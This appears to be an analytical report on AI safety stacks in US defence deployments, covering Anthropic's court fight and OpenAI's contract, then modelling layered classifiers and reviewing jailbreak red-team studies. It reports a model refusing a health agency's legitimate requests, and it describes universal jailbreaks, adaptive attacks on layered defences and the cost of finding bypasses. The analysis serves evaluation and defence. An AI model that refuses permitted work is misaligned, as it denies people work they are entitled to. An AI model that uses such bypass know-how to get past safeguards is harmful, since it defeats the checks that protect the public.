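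Much more is public about how this worked for Anthropic, because it sued the government over a ban on its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model that the Department has used since March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them, and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change one, it had to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Department tested before approving it. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

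These facts come largely from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a reason to stress how little control it had, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage the system. But the government offered no evidence to contradict them. They also fit The Intercept's account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

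The court's description supports OpenAI's complaint that other developers relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It also confirms that a developer can deliver a model through the cloud and still not see how the customer uses it.

Few of the answers are public for OpenAI's own deployment. The company says it runs and updates the classifiers, and that it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. Its announcement does not specify whether cleared staff can read prompts, who receives a flag, whether the Department can delay or refuse an update, or who decides when the company and the Department disagree about the law.

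Even with generous access, secrecy rules would be an obstacle. A cleared researcher who found a suspicious request might not be allowed to describe it to the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract, if those executives lacked clearances. Repairing the stack after a new jailbreak would also be harder, because the prompt may be classified and staff would presumably have to reproduce the attack inside the network.

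The full contract would answer some of these questions by showing who has the right to look at what, but it would not show whether anyone had looked or what they found. That information would be in logs and incident reports, which the Department has good reason to keep secret whether or not they contain anything embarrassing.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 a dispute began over what OpenAI had agreed to supply. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the company's contract labelled P00003, which the government released in the same lawsuit. OpenAI's obligations included work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded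 P00003 that day.

OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected this wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract" with OpenAI.

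Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to the language. The Department's denial covered only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the language. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it. Releasing that text would probably settle whether the classified deployment includes the requirement. The signed version of P00003 would show what OpenAI accepted earlier that month.

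The meaning of the phrase is also debatable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it likely refers to "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also have a more innocent meaning, since the public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for air strikes and a military customer will want a model that answers many such questions. Civilian agencies also run into refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met them because it was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

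A model that rarely refuses can still have strict classifiers around it. But a "minimal" refusal rate would remove most of what the model's own safety training contributes to the stack. It would also be difficult to square with OpenAI's statement in February that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Both sides accept that the Department asked for such models at some point, since OpenAI's own explanation is that the Department proposed the wording. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, which it discloses in its articles.)

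### Who may refuse a lawful use

The Department holds that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to an appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Under Secretary Emil Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. At a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, objected to "an operational veto" and said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court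 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

This argument is serious because officers can't plan around a limit they don't know about, and voters can't remove an AI company's managers the way they can remove a government. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI deals, also worries about private companies making decisions in war that belong to states.

Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping its limits. First, Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Second, Anthropic thinks AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law doesn't protect Americans from that surveillance. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and its limits had already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive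 cyber operations. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Department wanted.

OpenAI argues that technical layers enforce limits better than a usage policy does, because a classifier can block a request that a policy only prohibits, and specialists on site can help correct a classifier that fails. Amodei rejected this in an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published and the California court summarised. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Department had said about it "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor that had just won a deal after his own company was shut out, and the court's summary gives no technical grounds for the charge. Anthropic had held out for written bans that it had no way to check. OpenAI accepted weaker written limits and says it has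 the technical means to enforce stricter ones, but outsiders can't confirm this.

The Department's objection to a veto should apply more strongly to OpenAI's arrangement, at least as OpenAI describes it. Anthropic could not have blocked any request to a model it had delivered, whereas a developer with full discretion over blocking classifiers could block thousands. Perhaps the Department expects the safety stack to block only what the contract already forbids, or perhaps OpenAI's discretion has limits that neither side has published. The Department may also object less to safeguards than to a supplier that argues about policy in public.

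### Eight agreements in May

OpenAI had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complained in July that the Department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

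She asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, whether any company had received terms that the Department had not offered Anthropic, and which safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons the Department had accepted. The answers would show whether OpenAI's layers had become a standard or applied only to OpenAI. But she did not ask who can read the prompts or change a classifier, and a list of safeguards would be hard to evaluate without knowing that. Several of the eight companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, would run the safeguards around a particular model.

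Her letter also cites the Department's report that more than 1.3 million of its employees used its AI tools and generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Ten million prompts over that period would come to about 66,000 a day. These figures cover the Department's AI use in general, and classified use may be far smaller. But at anything like this volume, human reviewers could read only a tiny sample, so any verification would depend on the classifiers.

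### Anthropic in court

On 24 February, three days before OpenAI signed, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful uses". He warned that if it refused, the Department would declare it a supply chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Department applied the supply chain risk label, which excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems, under two statutes. A disagreement over limits can end this way when the customer is a government. OpenAI says it opposed the label.

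Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August the California court struck down the first. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", and the majority concluded that the Act requires no hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

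The appeals court's reasoning bears directly on safety stacks. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a disease-control agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable for the Department to fear that a refusal during an active operation could cost lives. The California court had given similar evidence much less weight, noting that the agency had been using the commercial model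 and that Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

In the majority's view, a model's training can itself be a supply chain risk, and training is the one layer a developer can't leave out of the model it delivers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar argument from seventeen former officials, who said in a brief supporting Anthropic that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to a designation. The risk of designation is probably smaller for a company that has accepted "all lawful purposes", since the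 majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. But that company would still have reason to hesitate before tightening a classifier against the Department's wishes.

The California injunction and the designation that the appeals court upheld both remain in force, so the Department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

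## How much protection layers add in theory

Even a developer with full control of its safety stack has to work out how much each extra layer adds. That depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers fail on the same requests.

### Multiplying miss rates

Layers fail independently if getting past one makes a request no more likely to get past the next. In that case, the chance that a harmful request passes all $n$ layers is the product of their miss rates:

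$$P = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$$

In a hypothetical stack with three layers, the model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests, an input classifier misses 10 per cent, and an output classifier misses 20 per cent. Together they let through 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent of harmful requests, although none of the layers is impressive alone.

A layer belongs in this product only if it checks the content that carries the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. An input classifier cuts the success rate of a direct attack from 40 to 12 per cent. If the attacker hides instructions in one of the documents, the classifier cuts the success rate only from 80 to 76 per cent, because it checks the user's message and not the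 document.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

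### Why layers miss the same requests

Programs developed separately can still share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

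Language models have even more in common than programmers do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer that upgrades both its model and its classifiers may therefore get layers that each miss less but share a larger proportion of their misses.

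Layers with nothing in common can still fail together, because some requests are harder for every layer to catch. Suppose that two unrelated classifiers each miss 5 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests and 50 per cent of well-disguised ones, and that a tenth of harmful requests are well disguised. Each classifier then misses 9.5 per cent overall, so the product formula predicts that 0.9 per cent will get past both. The true figure is 2.7 per cent, almost all of it disguised requests.

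To allow for overlap, the formula needs conditional miss rates, meaning each layer's miss rate on the requests that the earlier layers have already missed:

$$P = m_1 \times m_{2\mid 1} \times m_{3\mid 1,2}$$

In the invented stack, the input classifier might miss 30 per cent of the requests that the model would comply with, and the output classifier might miss half of those that get past both the model and the input classifier. The stack would then let through 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 per cent of requests, 7.5 times the 0.4 per cent expected if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because the individual miss rates could still be 20, 10 and 20 per cent.

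It doesn't take a very high correlation to do this. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation

$$P = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent, a correlation of one third is enough to raise the joint miss rate from 2 to 6 per cent, which is the same as raising the input classifier's conditional miss rate from 10 to 30 per cent.

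Reliability engineers often model the overlap as a common cause, a single event that disables every barrier. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability of such an event from the barriers' remaining independent failures. For three layers this gives

$$P = q_c + (1-q_c)\,q_1 q_2 q_3$$

where $q_c$ is the probability of the common cause and $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the miss rates when it is absent. The "beta factor" is the share of a layer's failures that come from the common cause.

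A universal jailbreak is an obvious common cause of failure in a safety stack. If 2 per cent of harmful requests use one that gets past all three layers, and the individual miss rates stay at 20, 10 and 20 per cent, the stack lets through about 2.3 per cent. The beta factor of the input classifier is 20 per cent in this case, since 2 of the 10 percentage points in its miss rate come from the jailbreak. Halving every layer's other misses would still leave the total at a little over 2 per cent, while finding and fixing the jailbreak would bring it below 0.3 per cent. This is a strong argument for the repair work at the end of OpenAI's stack.

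### Which layers are likely to fail together

To spot shared failures, nuclear engineers usually group components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, according to the US regulator, the NRC. Two classifiers from one developer are similar in all four respects. They screen for the same content, the same team trains them and updates them from the same collection of known attacks, and they process much the same text.

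Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much it matters whether combined checks are of different kinds. The checks reviewed actions proposed by an AI agent, such as deleting a database, and the test included 560 actions that they should have stopped. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent would have got past both judges, but 5.2 per cent did. A list of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4 per cent alone, but only 1.3 per cent got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

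Yang also calculated how many independent layers would give the same protection as each pair. Two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules and a judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all.

A layer that fails independently can still perform poorly. The standard rules did not cover cloud services, and they missed 53 per cent of actions involving them. Adding rules for the cloud cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the whole stack stopped nothing new because the judges had already caught those cases. Yang says only that the test detected no correlation between rules and judges, which is weaker than proving independence. Nobody in the test tried to evade the rules, whereas an attacker who knows a fixed rule can work around it.

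A human reviewer probably shares fewer weaknesses with a classifier than a second classifier would. A string of odd characters that throws off a neural network looks like nonsense to a person, and a reviewer can check whether a laboratory named in a request exists. There is little direct evidence on pairing human reviewers with classifiers. The closest study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), compared two kinds of automated grader and found that they agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. This suggests that a second machine adds less protection than its different design would lead one to expect, but it doesn't show that a person would catch what the machines miss, and a convincing cover story might fool both the person and the machines.

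Where human reviewers sit in the stack matters more than these differences. In most stacks, they see only what an earlier check flagged, like the second stage of a two-stage classifier, so they can clear users who were wrongly flagged but can't catch harmful requests that the check missed. To find those, they would have to read unflagged conversations. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of those, reviewers would read about 50,000 unflagged requests for each harmful one they found.

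A classifier may also pass doubtful cases to people, so its miss rate depends on whether anyone reviews them. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent counting those 47 as caught and 9.8 per cent counting them as missed.

### Repeated attempts and bans

All these figures are for a single request, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

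$$1-(1-s)^k$$

At a success rate of 0.4 per cent per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 173 attempts give an even chance. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that half of sophisticated attackers got through within ten tries, which would correspond to a success rate of only 6.7 per cent per try.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. A classifier sent the same prompt 1,000 times will mostly return the same verdict. An average success rate of 0.4 per cent could also mean that four attackers in 1,000 have a jailbreak that always works and the rest have nothing, in which case repeated attempts help nobody. But attackers learn from refusals, so a skilled one may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

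Bans change the calculation because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt also carries a probability $b$ of ending the attacker's access. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-b)}$$

With $s$ at 0.4 per cent and $b$ at 5 per cent, this comes to about 7 per cent. An account now lasts about 20 attempts on average instead of 1,000, although the stack is no more accurate on any single request.

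The benefit shrinks if the attacker can open new accounts. A second account raises the chance of success to 14 per cent, nine accounts raise it to 50 per cent, and 52 bring it back to 98 per cent. An attacker may be able to open 52 accounts in an afternoon if each requires only an email address, but most people would struggle to get even a second if each requires a verified identity. Identity checks therefore affect how well a ban works, as well as who qualifies for trusted access.

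Overlapping layers also make bans less effective. In the common-cause example, where each attempt has a 2.3 per cent chance of success, the chance of success on one account rises from 7 to 32 per cent.

The same problem affects OpenAI's argument that a biological attacker would need help at many steps. In the invented stack, an attacker who needs three successes before a ban has about a 0.04 per cent chance of getting them if the successes are independent. But if the first success yields a jailbreak that works on every later question, the chance stays near 7 per cent.

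### Rare misuse and false alarms

A developer could try to raise the chance of a ban by flagging more users, but the rarity of misuse makes this expensive. Let $\pi$ be the share of users who are misusers, $m$ the classifier's miss rate, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of legitimate users it flags. The share of flagged users who really are misusers is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

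In a service with ten million users, 100 of whom are trying to cause serious harm, an excellent classifier might flag 99 of the 100 and only one in 1,000 of the others. It would still flag about 10,000 legitimate users, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users would be misusers. For half of them to be misusers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the rate of misuse.

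An automatic ban on every flagged user would therefore punish about 100 innocent people for each misuser it removed. Human review is fairer, but at ten minutes a case it would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. A stricter threshold that caught the last misuser and doubled the false positives would add 10,000 innocent people to the review queue. Developers can wait for several flags before acting, which helps if false alarms are random, but a virologist who triggers a biology classifier once will probably trigger it again.

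Extra layers usually add false positives too, since any one of them can block a request. In the illustrative chatbot of Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output classifiers together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests. Two layers block fewer legitimate requests in total when they wrongly flag the same ones than when they flag different ones.

Even this calculation can be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts, written to resemble harmful ones, through seven safeguards on a small open-weight model. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once, but the full stack refused 83. Some of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's instructions, which changed what the later ones checked.

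### The numbers that theory can't supply

The formulas show which numbers matter, but a developer has to measure them. A safeguard's miss rate also depends on the kind of attack. The strongest safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3 per cent of one kind of attack and 19 per cent of another. From separate tests of six weaker safeguards, they predicted that 47 per cent of attacks would succeed against the combined stack, but 57 per cent did.

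Correlations are even harder to measure, because they depend on the few requests that get past several layers at once. A developer would need about 750 independent test attacks without a single success to show with 95 per cent confidence that its whole stack misses less than 0.4 per cent of harmful requests. Those attacks would also have to resemble what real misusers send, which a developer's own records show only in part.

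## Controlled tests of layered safeguards

A developer can gather test attacks by hiring people to try to get past a model's safeguards and grading every answer they obtain. These testers are usually more skilled and persistent than most misusers, so their results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary harmful request succeeds, but better evidence of how much work it takes to get past a safety stack.

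### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic's first trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and none found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then tested a more lenient version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. It cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by just under a quarter.

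This comparison isolates the effect of the classifiers unusually well, because the model and the prompts stayed the same. But nobody adapted the prompts to what the classifiers blocked. Later, attackers who did adapt their prompts found the two ways around the design that led Anthropic to replace it.

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported trials of the old design and three successors. Participants competed for bounties by looking for one approach to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from an unguarded model. The grader's instructions, taken from Sharma and colleagues, included considering whether an incomplete answer still made significant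 progress. An approach that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computing (first system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
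| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no approach worked on all eight questions. Four approaches had worked on all eight against the first system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one had done so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

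The savings in computing are large and hard to dispute, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic ran the last system silently on live traffic during December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall can't come from the new architecture. The last system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

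The gain in robustness is the least certain, because the figure for the last system is based on a single high-risk vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series. The data are consistent with a real improvement but don't establish its size.

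A footnote in the paper also shows that results can depend on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in 569,000 attempts, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Anthropic was testing its own safeguards. The fullest comparison across companies comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit that had also helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same attack prompts on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, in two rounds that ended in mid-July 2026.

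The team built its prompts from 67 building blocks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than a hundred million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand from blocks that tend to work. They then combined the prompts with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals are technical requests with little legitimate use however the user phrases them, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are requests with an openly harmful purpose.

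Running every prompt against every goal on four models would have taken more than two million attempts. FAR.AI therefore first tried each prompt on eight goals per domain and dropped it from that domain if it worked on fewer than half. It tested the remaining prompts on 24 new goals and then on the full 72. The team counted a prompt as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the goals in at least one domain.

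| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 expert-built prompts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expertise helped more than the raw counts suggest, because there were only half as many expert-built prompts as random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert-built prompts were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The expert's prompts mostly did better in domains where random search had already done well, so the expert seems to have used their skill to exploit known weak points.

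FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in two of the older models it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Ten expert-built prompts worked across biology on Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number that worked was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI apparently strengthened its protection against biological misuse but left its other protections largely unchanged.

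The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, screens each prompt cheaply and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests. The formula multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries needed, with a correction for near-identical jailbreaks. It leaves out the cost of accounts lost to bans, which can make repeated attempts much more expensive. The cost per domain ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cyber was the most expensive domain for both. These costs are higher than the overall averages because an attacker who will accept any domain succeeds sooner.

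For the two models on which random search never succeeded, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of $14,200 in each domain. The bound comes from a standard statistical rule that after 1,000 failures in a row, as many as three prompts in every thousand might still work. The same bound applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search failed on every model. A longer search with no successes would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

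### Limits of the comparison

FAR.AI used an automated scorer to decide which answers were harmful, and its red-team staff checked 600 responses by hand. The scorer agreed with them on 89 per cent and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of harmless responses, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the true jailbreaks.

With that miss rate, a prompt that really worked on every goal in a domain would score about 76 per cent on average, barely over the threshold. One that worked on nine goals in ten would score about 69 per cent and fall below it. In biology the scorer missed a third of true jailbreaks, so even a perfect prompt would average only 67 per cent, which may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks there. However, the misses could be concentrated among borderline answers, in which case a strong prompt would lose fewer points, and the ten expert-built prompts that worked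 on Grok 4.3 show that passing in biology was possible.

The scorer's miss rate for the most robust models is unknown. The hand-checked sample included no responses from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks among the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so there were none for the scorer to miss. Timm and colleagues argue that scoring errors don't affect the ranking. For Grok and Gemini, the nearly equal miss rates are good support for this. For the Claude and GPT models it is an assumption, although the scorer would have to be far worse on them to record no jailbreaks where there were hundreds.

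A more serious limit is that no attack adapted to what a model did, apart from follow-up messages scripted in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, but acknowledges they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adaptive attacks would therefore be most likely to change the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier experiment, described in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They built a layered pipeline that stopped conventional attacks but often failed against one that targeted the layers in turn. Outsiders had also reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a month before FAR.AI tested it.

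The comparison covers only chat, not agents that use tools or work through long tasks, so it leaves out much of what a cyberattacker would want from a model.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets bad advice on a weapon may be no better off than one who gets a refusal. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and they advise against relying on it.

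### A pass mark for safeguards

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date protections so that attackers can't reliably use any known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks to get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model may pass and still be insecure, because the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks or any other kind of harm. Failure means that the model lacks protections competitors have already publicly described and deployed.

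The standard is close to the measurable target that the companies' own safety frameworks mostly lack. Its weakness is that a developer can train against a published list of attacks. FAR.AI keeps the details of successful prompts out of the public version and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Even so, a standard built from known attacks will always be a weaker test than a well-prepared attacker.

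### Whether layering made the difference

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered stacks at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but their study doesn't isolate the effect of layering because they attacked each service as a whole and never switched a layer off. The services also differ in their underlying models, their refusal training, and the staff time and money spent on finding and fixing jailbreaks.

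The choice of reasoning setting doesn't explain the gap. Models that reason for longer before answering are generally harder to jailbreak, but FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning setting throughout, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the first screening at a medium setting.

Having more than one layer can't be enough by itself. Google runs activation probes in Gemini, and if those probes covered the version FAR.AI tested, 231 of the 500 expert-built prompts still got past them. How well a company builds its layers and which domains it trains them on probably matter more than how many it has.

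OpenAI's own tests give some indication of what the outer layers contribute. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself refused 59 per cent of the requests in an internal set of cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI attacked the complete service and found no universal jailbreak in that domain. Classifiers may account for much of the difference, but OpenAI's attacks may also be harder than FAR.AI's. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the comparison, refused 91.5 per cent of the same set, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the improvement extends to longer tasks. If the outer layers stayed the same, they would now have fewer jailbreaks left to catch.

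To test layering properly, researchers would turn off one model's safeguards one at a time and repeat the same 1,500 prompts at each step. The results would include the conditional miss rates needed to apply the theory, at least for fixed attacks. Only a developer can run this experiment or give outsiders enough access to run it. OpenAI has shown private testers which stage of its stack blocked each attempt, so it must be able to collect most of the data. The closest existing test is still Anthropic's comparison with and without classifiers, which used a model and a classifier that are now long out of date.

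### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert got answers about biological misuse from the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

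That fortyfold increase is the best-known evidence that safeguards are improving, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work, Davies (2025) gave a time of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI testers had also found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. They saw almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 fit that conclusion well.

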